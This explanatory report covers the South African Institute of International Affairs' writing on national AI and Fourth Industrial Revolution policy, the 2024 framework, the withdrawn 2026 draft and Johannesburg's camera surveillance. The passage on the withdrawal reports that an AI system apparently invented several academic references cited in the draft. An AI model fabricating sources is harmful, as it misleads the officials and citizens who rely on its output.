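# The South African Institute of International Affairs on South Africa's national AI policy

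## What SAIIA is and how it came to comment on AI policy

The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) is an independent think tank in Johannesburg that works mainly on foreign policy, African governance, trade and climate. Since 2019 it has also published papers and hosted discussions on digital technology and artificial intelligence, including some on how South Africa should govern them. South Africa has no national AI policy in force. The government published a draft in April 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later.

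SAIIA's writing on AI is a small body of work, and most of it deals with Southern Africa as a region.

### The institute

SAIIA traces its origins to discussions at the Versailles Peace Conference after the First World War, but it only became a formal institution in 1934, in Cape Town. Before the Second World War it had no permanent office and spent much of its effort on contacts abroad. It began moving inland between 1944 and 1954 and eventually settled in Jan Smuts House, on the Johannesburg campus of the University of the Witwatersrand. Volunteers ran branches in other cities, and by 1983 there were eleven. In the 1970s its conferences and papers covered subjects such as the future of South West Africa, now Namibia. In 1993 it launched an academic journal, the *South African Journal of International Affairs*.

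The institute calls itself an "independent, non-government think tank", and the directory On Think Tanks, in its entry *South African Institute of International Affairs*, lists it as a non-profit. The accounts in SAIIA's *Annual Review 2021-22* (2023) show revenue of R38.8 million in the year to June 2022. Grants supplied R33.6 million, or about 86%, and commissioned research R3.4 million. Members' subscriptions brought in less than half a million rand.

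Much of the grant money comes from abroad. That year's list of funders included the foreign ministries of the Netherlands and Norway, the aid agencies of Germany and Sweden, the US State Department, the Open Society Foundations and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. It also included the Secretariat of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), the 16-country regional bloc to which South Africa belongs. SAIIA's authors address many of their recommendations on digital policy to this Secretariat. An older, undated list, SAIIA's *Core Funders*, puts the Swedish agency and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation at the top. Neither list includes a technology company or the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, which leads on AI policy in the South African government. It is hard to judge from outside how far the donors' priorities influence SAIIA's choice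 of subjects.

SAIIA divides its research among five programmes: African Governance and Diplomacy, Climate and Natural Resources, Economic Resilience and Inclusion, Foreign Policy, and SAIIA Futures. Its website links the AI material to three of them, but not to Foreign Policy.

### From regional industry to AI

SAIIA came to AI through regional industrial policy. In 2018 SADC was looking for a common position on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, or 4IR, the World Economic Forum's label for economic change driven by AI, big data, connected devices and related technologies. (The first three revolutions came with steam, electricity and electronics.) To help, Chelsea Markowitz (2019), in *Harnessing the 4IR in SADC*, set out to map how ready the member states were. Her case studies were South Africa, Lesotho and Malawi, chosen as strong, middling and weak performers on an African Development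 Bank index of communications infrastructure. The study was meant for a regional body, but its South African case study assessed the country's domestic policy on broadband, skills and innovation.

AI was a minor topic in that paper. Markowitz listed it with 3D printing, blockchain and cloud computing, and defined it as software "able to complete processes traditionally completed by humans", giving robots, self-driving vehicles and drones as examples. She called the 4IR a "catch-all term" and wrote mostly about affordable internet access and digital skills, which she treated as the groundwork for everything else.

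SAIIA's work on governance also gave it a reason to take up technology. It has worked for years on the African Peer Review Mechanism, under which African states volunteer to let other African states examine their governance. For the research agenda that began in 2021/22, it named its governance theme "African governance, democracy and human rights in the digital age". In its review of that year, SAIIA argued that weak regional oversight could embolden authoritarian governments to abuse their powers over digital technology, and it called for policies that put human rights first. Facial recognition and data protection were close to its existing work of judging governments on elections and the rule of law. Its website lists ["Technology"]([S30]) under Governance, alongside migration and nuclear governance.

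The Futures programme gave SAIIA a method, foresight, as well as a subject. Its researchers bring officials and experts together in workshops, sketch several ways a region or sector could develop, and ask which decisions would still make sense in each. For example, SAIIA ran four online workshops on the future of higher and vocational education for UNESCO's Southern African office in 2021, followed by two days of meetings in Cape Town. Much of the later AI material comes from this programme. Foresight suits broad questions, such as which skills young people will need, better than line-by-line comment on a government draft, and this probably explains some of the gaps in SAIIA's output.

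SAIIA also came to AI policy through the G20, a forum of major economies, the European Union and the African Union. The presidency rotates every year. A group of think tanks called Think20, or T20, advises the G20. SAIIA's chief executive, Elizabeth Sidiropoulos, co-chaired a T20 task force during Italy's presidency in 2021. When South Africa held the presidency, from December 2024 to November 2025, SAIIA was one of the three South African institutes that convened the T20. The South African government set up a G20 task force on AI, data governance and innovation for its presidency, which made AI part of SAIIA's ordinary diplomatic work.

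### National policy in outline

President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2019, and the government published its report in October 2020. In August 2024 the department issued a National AI Policy Framework for comment. It gazetted a full draft policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public until 10 June to respond. The draft built on the 2024 framework, according to the law firm Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026). On 26 April the government announced that it was withdrawing the draft, as the law firm DLA Piper recounted in *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). A redraft is pending.

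### What SAIIA has published and hosted

In July 2026, SAIIA's web page for the tag "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" listed four publications, two events and one news item. The list below includes these items and related work without the tag, in order of date.

- October 2019, tagged: Markowitz's study of the 4IR is a research paper, number 303 in SAIIA's Occasional Paper series.
- March 2020, untagged: SAIIA announced a webinar on the 4IR with the SADC Secretariat for "Wednesday, 31 March 2020", a date that fell on a Tuesday, so the event may belong to 2021.
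- March 2021, tagged: Michael Kwet (2021), in *The City Surveillance State*, a policy briefing by an outside author, examined Johannesburg's camera networks.
- March 2022, untagged: SAIIA (2022) published a paper on the future of industry in SADC, which took in the 4IR.
- November 2022, untagged: SAIIA's *SADC Futures of Digital Geopolitics* (2022) is a research paper on how the region could gain more control over its data and digital systems.
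- November 2023, untagged: "How to Achieve African Digital Sovereignty" is a short article that the news site Polity republished on its page *South African Institute of International Affairs*.
- August 2024, tagged: Melody Musoni, Litha Mzinyati and Deon Cloete (2024), in *Futures of Digital Rights in SADC*, a research paper, covered the risks of AI as part of a wider argument about rights, and the Futures programme held an untagged webinar on it.
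- March 2025, tagged: SAIIA's *Skills Foresight in SADC* is a policy briefing on green, digital and AI skills, with one recommendation addressed to SAIIA's own Futures programme.
- April 2025, tagged: SAIIA's *South Africa's G20 Presidency* (2025) advertised an event at the Western Cape branch, where Adheesh Budree of the University of Cape Town was to speak on trade and technology.
- September 2025, tagged: SAIIA's *Harnessing AI for Trade Amid Global Tariff Pressures at WTO Public Forum* (2025) is a news item about a panel in Geneva that the institute hosted with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation.
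- November 2025, untagged: Mzinyati and Cloete (2025), in *Digital Public Infrastructure Futures*, a policy paper, dealt with digital identity, payments and data exchange in SADC.
- May 2026, tagged: SAIIA's *AI, Employment and Economic Inclusion in Africa* (2026) describes a webinar on AI and jobs, held with the Gates Foundation.

The tag page is incomplete. It lists nothing between March 2021 and August 2024, although SAIIA published at least two papers on closely related subjects in that period, and a search for untagged work can miss papers too. Still, other listings also suggest that SAIIA publishes little on AI. Of the twelve most recent titles in its Policy Insights series in May 2026, only the paper on digital infrastructure was about technology, and none was about national AI policy. Polity's page has about forty SAIIA articles from September 2022 to May 2024, of which roughly ten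 concern Russia or the war in Ukraine and none mentions AI in its title.

Even less of the material is about South Africa alone. Three of the four tagged publications are about SADC as a whole, and the fourth, Kwet's briefing, is about one city. The May 2026 webinar is the only listed item whose description mentions the draft national policy. Jeanette Morwane, a chief director in the department, sat on the panel. SAIIA's account of the event presents the draft as an example of the deliberate governance that Africa needs, but omits that the government had withdrawn it a month earlier.

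SAIIA's web versions of *Harnessing the 4IR in SADC*, *The City Surveillance State* and *Futures of Digital Rights in SADC* all carry a notice that the views belong to the authors and "do not necessarily reflect the views" of the institute. Such notices are common among think tanks. Kwet, for example, wanted hard bans on much of the camera surveillance in South African cities, but SAIIA's decision to publish him does not make that the institute's position. The institute does sometimes speak in its own name, as in "SAIIA's View on COP28", an article on the UN climate summit that Polity carried in November 2023. SAIIA's AI tag page has no equivalent statement on South Africa's AI policy, so the recommendations in these papers are best credited to the people who wrote them, and remarks at the events to the speakers.

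## Connectivity, skills and coordination first: SAIIA on the presidential commission

SAIIA published Chelsea Markowitz's paper on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, Occasional Paper 303, in October 2019, six months after President Ramaphosa named the members of his commission on the same subject. She could judge the commission by little more than its terms of reference and membership list. But she was clear about what South Africa needed from it: cheaper internet access, better digital skills, and government departments that worked together.

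### The case for connectivity and skills

Markowitz started from the concern that automation threatens the way poor countries have usually grown, which is by moving large numbers of people into low-wage factory work. She thought nobody could accurately predict how fast jobs would change, but governments could be sure that AI, connected devices and the other 4IR technologies all need reliable and affordable broadband, and that competition increasingly favours countries with digital skills. So spending on access and skills makes sense even if forecasts about particular technologies turn out wrong. In her view, most international writing on the 4IR neglected this because it came from rich countries where nearly everyone was already online.

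She wrote that African governments should put most of their effort into the foundations, but should not ignore AI in the meantime. She also wanted them to encourage investment in new technologies so that they would not fall further behind.

She reviewed policy documents and interviewed policy and industry experts. Her footnotes cite seven interviewees, all anonymous, so readers cannot check what they contributed. The main figures come from published surveys and indices. In each of her three countries, she looked first at supply, meaning the networks and rules that provide access, and then at demand, meaning the education, skills and research that let people use it.

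| Country | 3G coverage | People online | Main obstacle, according to Markowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 93% | 53% | Price of data, followed by skills |
| Lesotho | 90% | 30% | Digital skills and awareness |
| Malawi | 42% | 13.8% | Networks, and little official interest |

The comparison between South Africa and Lesotho is the best part of the paper. The two countries had almost the same coverage, but people stayed offline for different reasons. Among Lesotho's households without internet, 35% did not know how to use it and only 6% cited the cost of the service. In South Africa, 47% of people named the cost of data as the main barrier, and 36% named the cost of devices. South Africa ranked 36th of 49 African countries on the price of a gigabyte of prepaid data, although it had the most developed infrastructure in the region. Building more towers would have done little for people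 who already had a signal but could not afford to use it.

Markowitz blamed both the companies and the state for the prices. Vodacom and MTN held more than 80% of the mobile market and faced little price competition. The government had been slow to release radio spectrum, the frequencies that wireless networks need. It planned to free some of them by switching off analogue television, but moved the deadline from 2011 to 2015 and then to 2020. A review of communications policy that began in 2012 produced a white paper in 2016, which the government had still not implemented in 2019. She also described constant leadership changes at the communications department and the regulator, and said some appointments were politically motivated.

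Digital skills were also weak. South Africa ranked 95th in the world on a 2016 measure of them, compared with 58th on a 2018 innovation index. It had tax breaks for research, a new e-skills institute and a proposed innovation fund, among other schemes, but different departments ran them and no national plan connected them.

The South African figures come from 2017 and 2018 sources, and some are now out of date. The regulator auctioned the delayed spectrum in March 2022. By 2025 roughly three-quarters or more of South Africans were using the internet, so it is no longer true that nearly half the country is offline. But this figure doesn't show whether people can afford enough data, because someone who buys a small bundle once a week also counts as online.

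### Fast government and slow consultation

The World Economic Forum proposed "agile governance" as a remedy for slow policymaking. Under this approach, a government lets companies try out a technology on a small scale, often in a regulatory sandbox, before it writes the rules. It then drafts the rules with the companies and researchers, and keeps revising them. Markowitz liked much of this and took from it the ideas of piloting before regulating ("design thinking") and treating policies as parts of one changing system ("systems thinking").

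But she also thought that good policy in an unequal region requires extensive consultation, which takes time. The Forum replied that agile policymaking can include more people, since it brings in more groups and never closes the discussion. Markowitz was not fully persuaded, and described the time that thorough policy takes as a "remaining tension". Her doubt seems right, because the people a government can consult quickly are those with offices, lawyers and an internet connection, and they are the least likely to suffer from a bad digital policy.

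Her cases are Malawi and South Africa, which both wanted to use "TV white space" (unused broadcasting frequencies) to bring cheap internet to rural areas. Malawi moved quickly, running trials in 2013 and letting a commercial operator start in 2017, but it never finished the regulations, and the company that had run the trials later dissolved over internal problems. South Africa's state research council, the CSIR, spent four years on training and trials, and the country got its regulations. The slower process got further here, though two cases can't prove much.

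Markowitz also looked at two countries she considered examples of good practice. South Korea has a single ministry for science and ICT, which publishes detailed statistics on research and internet use. She concluded that splitting science policy from digital policy holds countries back, as she believed it had in Southern Africa. Rwanda adopted a three-stage plan in 2000 and completed each stage before starting the next, whereas many of its neighbours replaced plans they had only half carried out. The number of internet users in Rwanda rose from 25,000 in 2002 to 1.2 million in 2014.

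Markowitz warned readers to take both comparisons loosely, and the warning applies more to the Rwandan one. She attributed Rwanda's success partly to "high levels of national political centralisation". A government that faces little opposition can follow a plan for fifteen years more easily than a coalition of competing interests can, but this doesn't help a country that also wants wide consultation. Data in Rwanda was also still relatively expensive.

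### The commission and its report

The president chaired the commission. According to the Presidency's *President appoints Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution*, its task was to identify policies, strategies and action plans that would make South Africa "a competitive global player". The South African Government's *President receives draft Diagnostic Report on 4IR* added that the commission should advise on using technology to expand the economy and create jobs. In *4IR Presidential Commission Induction*, the communications minister, Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, told members that the country's response also had to be linked to the struggle against poverty, unemployment and inequality.

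The deputy chair was Tshilidzi Marwala, an AI researcher who headed the University of Johannesburg. ITWeb's *Industry heavyweights appointed to 4IR commission* (2019) listed the chief executives of Vodacom and the broadcaster MultiChoice, and an executive from Cisco, among the 30 members. Club of Mozambique reported that another member, Lindiwe Matlali, ran a charity that teaches children to code. Officials from several departments, led by the communications department, provided the secretariat.

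Markowitz gave this a qualified welcome. She approved of the spread of members across government, business and universities, but pointed out that only four of the 30 were under 35. She thought the call for a mechanism to coordinate 4IR programmes was the most important line in the terms of reference. She also wanted the commission to bring in existing policies on broadband, data protection and cybersecurity, which the terms did not mention. Above all, she wanted it to publish "urgently" how it would work with the National Treasury and the departments responsible for trade, science and communications. Otherwise, she thought, it might remain "a gathering of intellectuals". She did not comment on the seat for Vodacom's chief executive, although her own paper had criticised the company's hold on the market.

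The government had promised the commission's report for early 2020 in *A national strategy for harnessing the fourth industrial revolution*, an essay published by Brookings. Marwala and the minister did not hand the report to the president until 6 August, according to the Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020). Cabinet then approved publication, and the report appeared in the Government Gazette of 23 October, as Mzekandaba wrote in *It's time for a revolution* (2020).

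Marwala said the report had eight main recommendations, which IOL's *Fourth industrial revolution presidential commission hands over landmark report to Ramaphosa* listed:

- build people's skills for the 4IR
- set up a national AI institute
- set up an advanced manufacturing institute
- set up a national data centre
- give small businesses incentives to adopt the technologies, and encourage new industries
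- review, amend or create policy and legislation
- build 4IR infrastructure that fits with existing infrastructure
- create a council in the presidency to coordinate the strategy

AI was one of several subjects in the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020). The commissioners observed that most countries' strategies since 2017 had centred on AI, but they deliberately looked at other models as well, such as manufacturing in Germany and Malaysia and digital public services in Singapore. The International Science Council (2025) recounted in a case study of South Africa that the commissioners also wanted the state to have its own ability to do AI research and put it to use.

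On several points the commissioners came close to Markowitz. They named poor coordination among state bodies as an old weakness of industrial policy, and they wanted state-owned companies to stop duplicating networks. They quoted a World Bank draft which found that affordability now explained the digital divide better than coverage did. They favoured a school curriculum that taught computational thinking over simply handing out devices. They also had the same difficulty over speed. They called for an "agile, flexible approach" to regulation, a process open to all members of society, and a formal impact assessment of each new policy. Each of these is reasonable, but they will often conflict, and the commissioners did not say which should take priority.

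The proposed council met about half of Markowitz's request. It would handle coordination from the presidency, where it would have some authority over ministers. But she had asked for the commission to work with named departments and the Treasury from the start, so that it could improve existing programmes. The commission instead proposed a new body when its work was ending. The commissioners wrote that existing and future institutions would have to take over the commission's work.

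The follow-through has been partial. The department launched an AI institute in November 2022 with the University of Johannesburg and Tshwane University of Technology. New law and policy have moved more slowly, at least for AI, and the country still has no national AI policy in force. According to the International Science Council, the science department promotes a whole-of-government approach to AI, which fits the purpose of the council though not its form. Still, the communications department, not a council in the presidency, issued both the 2024 framework and the 2026 draft policy. The commission's technology institutions seem to have been easier to start than its arrangements for getting departments to cooperate.

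### Gillwald's objection

Alison Gillwald, then executive director of the digital policy institute Research ICT Africa, thought the exercise had started from the wrong idea. She argued in *Fourth Industrial Revolution no quick fix* (2019) that excitement about the 4IR was distracting South Africa from the "unfinished business of redressing inequality". She regarded the concept as one of the "most successful lobbying and policy influence instruments of our time". In her account, the World Economic Forum had offered a ready-made vision of the future to governments that had not worked out their own, and South Africa had accepted it.

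She believed this did harm. Donors and governments were moving money from research on digital inclusion to AI, robotics, drones and blockchain. Yet researchers think at least 20% of a country's people must be online before broadband brings wider economic gains, and many African countries were below that level. She also distrusted the forecasts. A framework that the consultancy Accenture had prepared for the communications department forecast R5 trillion in value and 4 million jobs over ten years, but she could find no explanation of how Accenture had reached those figures. About 700,000 young people were entering the South African job market each year. She cited an estimate that absorbing them would take economic growth of around 10%, when forecasters expected 1.5%.

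Moll went further in the journal article *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, calling the idea an ideology that serves social and economic elites. Moll also saw little evidence that any such revolution was under way. Gillwald was more practical, accepting that advanced technologies could help with development if the right policies came first. In December 2020 she presented an alternative, which Research ICT Africa's *4IR technologies will not necessarily generate decent work* (2020) called a "New Digital Deal for Africa".

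Gillwald and Markowitz hardly disagree on the facts. Markowitz took much of her evidence on access and prices from a 2018 survey report that Gillwald had written with two colleagues. *Addressing SA's extreme digital inequality* (2019), by Gillwald, argued that South Africa would benefit from advanced technology only as fast as it reduced digital inequality. Occasional Paper 303 made nearly the same case in the same month.

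Markowitz and Gillwald disagreed about whether to accept the "fourth industrial revolution" (4IR) label. Markowitz knew the term was vague, but she hoped to use the attention that came with the president's endorsement to get broadband and skills onto the agenda. Gillwald expected the attention to go to the technologies instead. Three of the eight recommendations in the commission's report were for new centres devoted to AI, manufacturing and data, which is roughly what Gillwald feared. But the report also covered affordability and included a warning that moving fast without regard to inequality could widen the gap. When Marwala presented the findings to a business audience in August 2020, Engineering News ran the headline *South Africa's 4IR starts with proper spectrum allocation, incentives*. So the basics stayed in the discussion, but the label made them compete with more exciting projects.

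I think the more important disagreement is about why earlier reforms failed.

Markowitz traced South Africa's institutional disputes at least partly to the lack of a shared national vision, which strong leadership could supply. Gillwald pointed to the interests of companies, which had kept prices high, and of the state, which had collected licence fees and taxes that pushed prices higher. Both gained from the arrangement. Gillwald's explanation fits the record better. Markowitz's own paper describes how operators resisted new ways of closing the digital divide and how court challenges helped to delay the release of spectrum. A shared vision will not make a company that profits from expensive data cut its prices. Markowitz partly conceded this when she wrote that regulators must ultimately either compel the operators to widen access or let new ones in.

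### From access to ownership

SAIIA took up Markowitz's argument when it hosted a webinar on the 4IR with the SADC Secretariat. SAIIA's announcement opens with sentences taken almost word for word from her paper and advertises contributions on connectivity, skills and governance. The webinar probably took place in 2021, when 31 March fell on a Wednesday, although the announcement gives an earlier year. One talk covered findings from a UNESCO science report dated 2020, which also fits 2021.

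The institute's next long work on the subject moved closer to Gillwald's concerns. Gatune and Cloete (2022), in *SADC Industrialisation Futures*, cited Markowitz's point that the region was badly prepared and repeated her call for skills and infrastructure. But they were more interested in who would control the technology once it arrived. They built their scenarios around whether a few large companies would dominate the new industries, and whether economies would become sustainable or only be called sustainable. In the better futures, small firms use cheap renewable power and 3D printers to make specialised goods. In one of the worse ones, which they called "gig-economy sweatshops", a handful of platforms control hiring and push down pay. In another, robots run clean and profitable industries that employ hardly anyone, and inequality grows unless governments step in with something like a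 basic income.

Markowitz's paper lacked this point. Even if everyone in South Africa had cheap data and good digital skills, they could end up working for a platform that set their pay and could drop them at will. Gatune and Cloete therefore asked for strong anti-monopoly laws as well as better internet access. They also wanted the state-owned Development Bank of Southern Africa to finance new funds for innovation and for small firms.

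Gatune and Cloete argued that SADC's emphasis on science, technology, engineering and mathematics "misses the point", because workers will also need judgement, creativity, negotiation and the ability to solve complex problems. This is closer to Markowitz's view than it sounds, since they still called the technical subjects foundational and she had already asked schools to combine maths, science and coding with creativity and critical thinking. She differed from them more over what the skills were for. She wanted courses that matched what employers needed, while Gatune and Cloete thought that planning around jobs alone was too narrow and that care work, public services and a healthy environment should also count in any measure of economic wellbeing.

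Their view of automation has held up less well. They expected cheap African labour to slow the spread of robots, and cited a calculation that robots would not take over furniture-making in Kenya until 2032. That may hold for furniture, but the reasoning doesn't extend to software that does clerical work, customer service or programming, which needs no factory and costs about the same to run in Johannesburg as in London. SAIIA has since addressed AI explicitly, in its 2025 briefing on green, digital and AI skills and its May 2026 webinar on AI and jobs.

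## National AI rules and limits on surveillance: the 2024 framework and the withdrawn 2026 draft

The commission's 2020 report asked the government to review its laws and policies for the new technologies. The communications department has tried twice to write a policy for AI, with a short framework in 2024 and a full draft in 2026. Both set out principles for using AI fairly and safely but left most of the rules for later. Michael Kwet's SAIIA briefing on camera surveillance in Johannesburg is much stricter, because he wanted the state to give up some uses of AI altogether.

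### The 2024 framework

The department called its *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) a first step towards a national policy. It argued in about a dozen pages that South Africa should promote AI for economic growth and better public services, and that a policy would give regulators a basis for later rules and "potentially an AI Act".

The drafters began with a foresight exercise called the Futures Triangle, which is related to the methods SAIIA's Futures programme uses. It sorts the forces acting on a country into the push of the present (fast technical progress, demand for better services), the pull of the future (less unemployment and inequality) and the weight of the past. The drafters included the digital divide, outdated regulation and "institutional inertia" in the weight of the past.

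They then listed twelve pillars. For infrastructure, they wanted supercomputers, 4G and 5G networks and fibre. For skills, they wanted AI in the curriculum from basic education to university, specialised training and partnerships with industry. For privacy, they wanted common standards on how public and private bodies generate and use data, and stronger data protection law. For human control, they wanted people to stay involved in critical AI decisions, especially those involving generative AI. The remaining pillars covered research, government use of AI, ethics, security, explainability, bias, professional conduct and cultural values.

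Most pillars got two or three bullet points, with no budget, deadline or responsible body. The drafters hoped that separate strategies for health, education, finance and other sectors would produce a more coordinated effort, but they didn't say who would coordinate it. None of the pillars addressed the institutional inertia that the drafters had just identified, or the price of data, which Markowitz had found to be the main thing keeping South Africans offline.

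The department later dated the framework to August 2024, which is the better date to use, although some accounts say October 2024. The confusion is understandable, since *South Africa's AI dilemma*, by ISS African Futures, reports that the department never published the framework in the Government Gazette. (The ISS is the Institute for Security Studies, a separate body from SAIIA.) The public had until 29 November 2024 to comment. The ISS paper also recounts complaints about a top-down process, a website that didn't work properly, the lack of a clear method and a poor fit with the African Union's AI strategy.

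The department received 32 submissions. The reference list of its 2026 draft names 28 of the submitters, including Microsoft, Huawei, the banking association, the City of Cape Town and the Information Regulator, which enforces data protection law. SAIIA is not on the list, but it could have made one of the other four submissions. Its absence from the list also doesn't indicate what it thinks of the framework.

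### The 2026 draft

The department's *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) fills 86 pages of the Gazette. The department regrouped the twelve pillars into six and proposed seven new bodies:

- a National AI Commission, or AI Office, to coordinate policy and monitor progress
- an AI Ethics Board to deal with bias, privacy and fairness
- an AI Regulatory Authority to audit systems and issue certificates
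- an AI Ombudsperson to hear people who want to challenge an automated decision
- an AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people when nobody can establish who is liable for harm
- a National AI Safety Institute to study risks and write guidelines
- an AI-powered monitoring centre to make public services more efficient

The department would also run a forum for existing regulators, such as the Competition Commission and the Reserve Bank. The policy would then have three coordinators: the department that owns it, the new commission and the forum. The drafters hadn't settled the details, and the body called the Regulatory Authority in one section is called a Regulatory Council in the next. They modelled the superfund on the Road Accident Fund, a state scheme for crash victims that has been in financial trouble for years.

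Markowitz recommended that named departments and the National Treasury work together to fix the lack of connection between South Africa's digital schemes. The draft assigned roles to seven existing institutions, but not to the Treasury, and its timetable left the design and funding of the new bodies to 2026/27. It is hard to see how so many new institutions would have reduced the fragmentation she described.

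The draft was a clear improvement on the framework on access. The drafters wanted to treat internet access as a basic socio-economic right and proposed Wi-Fi hotspots, satellite links for remote areas and AI community centres. They acknowledged that many people could not afford to be online, but they offered no way to make mobile operators cut prices. They also wanted to phase out older networks, which would force people with old phones to buy new ones. The cost of devices was already the second most common barrier in the survey figures Markowitz used.

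Following the European Union's AI Act, the department planned to regulate AI systems according to how much harm they could do. It gave credit scoring, law enforcement and healthcare as examples of high-risk settings. Organisations in these settings would have to explain what their systems produced and name someone accountable for them. The department would draft rules for "unacceptable risks" first, then for high-risk uses, and later for everything else. Meanwhile, working groups would write strategies for sectors such as manufacturing, energy and transport.

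The department never named a use of AI that it considered unacceptable, whereas the European law bans some uses, including most police use of live facial recognition in public places. The drafters also compared four approaches, which put ethics, flexibility, economic growth or international standards first. They described the drawbacks of each and concluded that combining all four would be ideal. This avoids choosing between them, even though the drafters had just explained that strict ethical safeguards could slow the adoption of AI in law enforcement.

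The department admitted that the draft was a work in progress and that it had deliberately left the wording open so that experts and companies could help define the terms. Open wording is reasonable in a consultation, but it gives the public little to object to. The timetable was also out of date when the draft appeared, because it placed the final policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days earlier.

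### The withdrawal and the redraft

On 24 April 2026, News24 reported that some of the academic sources cited in the draft did not exist. The draft lists 67 references. As many as six were fictitious, apparently invented by an AI system, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Two days after the News24 report, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed the problem and withdrew the draft. His statement, carried by the government news agency in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (SAnews, 2026), called it "not a mere technical issue" and said it had damaged the draft's credibility.

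He was right to treat it as serious. Six false references suggest that nobody checked the draft properly before it went to Cabinet, even though it called for human judgement to take priority over AI in critical government functions. They don't show that any particular proposal was wrong, and many came from the framework or from public submissions.

The formal withdrawal took longer. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported Cabinet's approval on 5 June, and the notice of withdrawal appeared in the Gazette on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments. By then the department had suspended two officials while it investigated, and ITWeb reported that the department had begun to enforce an internal policy on AI use.

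Malatsi appointed an independent panel of seven experts to review the text, recommend changes and replace the bad citations. The news site TechCentral reported that the department expected to send a new version to Cabinet by November 2026 and to publish it for comment in January 2027. Departmental staff would help with the drafting, and the department told MyBroadband that keeping "a prominent role" was important.

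*Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the plan changed in July, with the government now providing guidelines and leaving each sector to write its own AI strategy. Sector strategies were already part of the April draft, so the change is probably less radical than the headline suggests. If the seven new bodies are dropped, the result could look more like the 2024 framework, with the hard decisions left to departments that differ widely in how much they know about AI.

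The timetable slipped too. In September, Malatsi promised a new draft by March, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). By late October, the team had a drafting deadline of 30 November, with the text due to reach Cabinet by March 2027 and public comment to follow, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). Six days before the drafting deadline, the officials rewriting the policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (TechCentral, 2026), which also reported that the committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. It isn't clear whether the team finished on time.

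After visiting Silicon Valley in November, President Ramaphosa separately gave his government 90 days to write a national AI action plan, according to *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The plan has four priorities: better public services, investment in data centres, local AI capabilities, and preparation for the risks. A small team led by the Presidency will have authority to coordinate departments. Ramaphosa warned that it must not become "a structure that produces reports without results". This is closer to what Markowitz wanted than anything in the April draft. But the plan is due in February 2027, before Cabinet is likely to have seen the policy, and Mzekandaba found it unclear how the two would fit together.

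### Cameras in Johannesburg

South African cities began using AI in policing well before the 2024 framework. For his March 2021 briefing, Kwet interviewed Johannesburg officials about the city's "Safe City" project. A business group installed 16 cameras around 2003 to protect banks, when crime was driving companies out of the city centre. The city took over around 2008 and installed a network of 216 cameras for about R51 million. In 2015 it began building a control centre, the Integrated Intelligence Operations Centre, for another R71 million.

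By the time of the briefing, the centre received pictures from 512 cameras on several separate networks. Most of the cameras were simple ones, and software at the centre did some basic analysis of the video. Facial recognition was still at the pilot stage. The equipment came from several countries:

| Equipment | Supplier |
|---|---|
| Basic cameras | Hikvision (China) |
| Video management | Genetec (Canada), Huawei (China) |
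| Number-plate recognition | Geutebrück (Germany), Huawei |
| Facial recognition | Huawei |
| Some video recorders | IBM (United States) |

The centre was also testing Cmore, a system from the state research council, the CSIR, that can combine data from cameras and other sensors. The city was considering whether to add pictures from private camera networks. The largest network belonged to Vumacam, a South African company that planned to run more than 100,000 cameras across the country. Kwet thought such "plug-in" networks were spreading because cities could not afford that many cameras themselves.

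Some officials were open with him, but IBM would not give details of its earlier work for the city, Huawei did not answer his emails, and the CSIR refused to discuss Cmore's use in policing.

Most worryingly, city officials told him they envisaged using facial recognition to police undocumented migrants and video analysis to police protests over poor public services. They also admitted they had no studies showing that the cameras reduced crime.

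Kwet concluded that South Africa should impose "hard bans" on state and corporate CCTV surveillance, surveillance centres and Big Data policing, which pools records from many sources to predict crime or pick out suspects. His detailed proposals are a little milder and would, for example, still let a shop keep a camera over its own door. He would close the centres and forbid video analysis in public places, except for rare purposes such as spotting a body on a railway line. He would also stop owners from linking cameras beyond a single site and limit how densely anyone could install them.

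He preferred bans to rules about proper use because he expected the rules not to last. Once a city has the cameras, a new mayor or a crisis can quickly end the legal limits on their use. This is a strong argument, and the officials' own plans for migrants and protesters support it.

The case for the cameras rests on violent crime in South Africa, where crime rates are among the highest in the world. In 2019 the city gave the press figures that appeared to show cameras reducing crime. Kwet answered that no independent, peer-reviewed study backed the city's claim, and that only reducing poverty, unemployment and inequality would really curb violent crime. As interim measures, he suggested street lighting and holding the police to account for abuse.

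Kwet's point about evidence is better than his point about causes. A city that has spent more than R120 million on surveillance should be able to show what the spending achieved. But people who are afraid of being robbed on the way home can't wait for inequality to fall, and a lack of studies doesn't prove the cameras fail. Kwet also wrote that residents should decide on any exceptions for limited surveillance. If a neighbourhood with many robberies voted for networked cameras, he would have to choose between his ban and his trust in residents. The best reason to keep the ban even then is that undocumented migrants, whom officials hoped to find with the cameras, would have no vote.

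The briefing is more than five years old and relies on interviews from 2018 to 2020, so the camera numbers and suppliers have probably changed. SAIIA's later paper on digital rights in SADC, by Musoni, Mzinyati and Cloete, was broader. It came out in the same month as the 2024 framework, so it is very unlikely to have been a response.

### What the national documents would have changed

In neither document did the department mention street cameras or facial recognition. It did make proposals that would affect them:

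| What Kwet wanted | 2024 framework | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Close city surveillance centres | Nothing | A new national centre to monitor public services |
| Ban video analysis in public places | Nothing specific | Stricter rules for high-risk uses, including law enforcement |
| Ban networks that pool cameras | Nothing | A system to combine data from different sectors |
| Publish all information on city systems | Openness about how AI uses and stores data | Public audits, and tools to track procurement |

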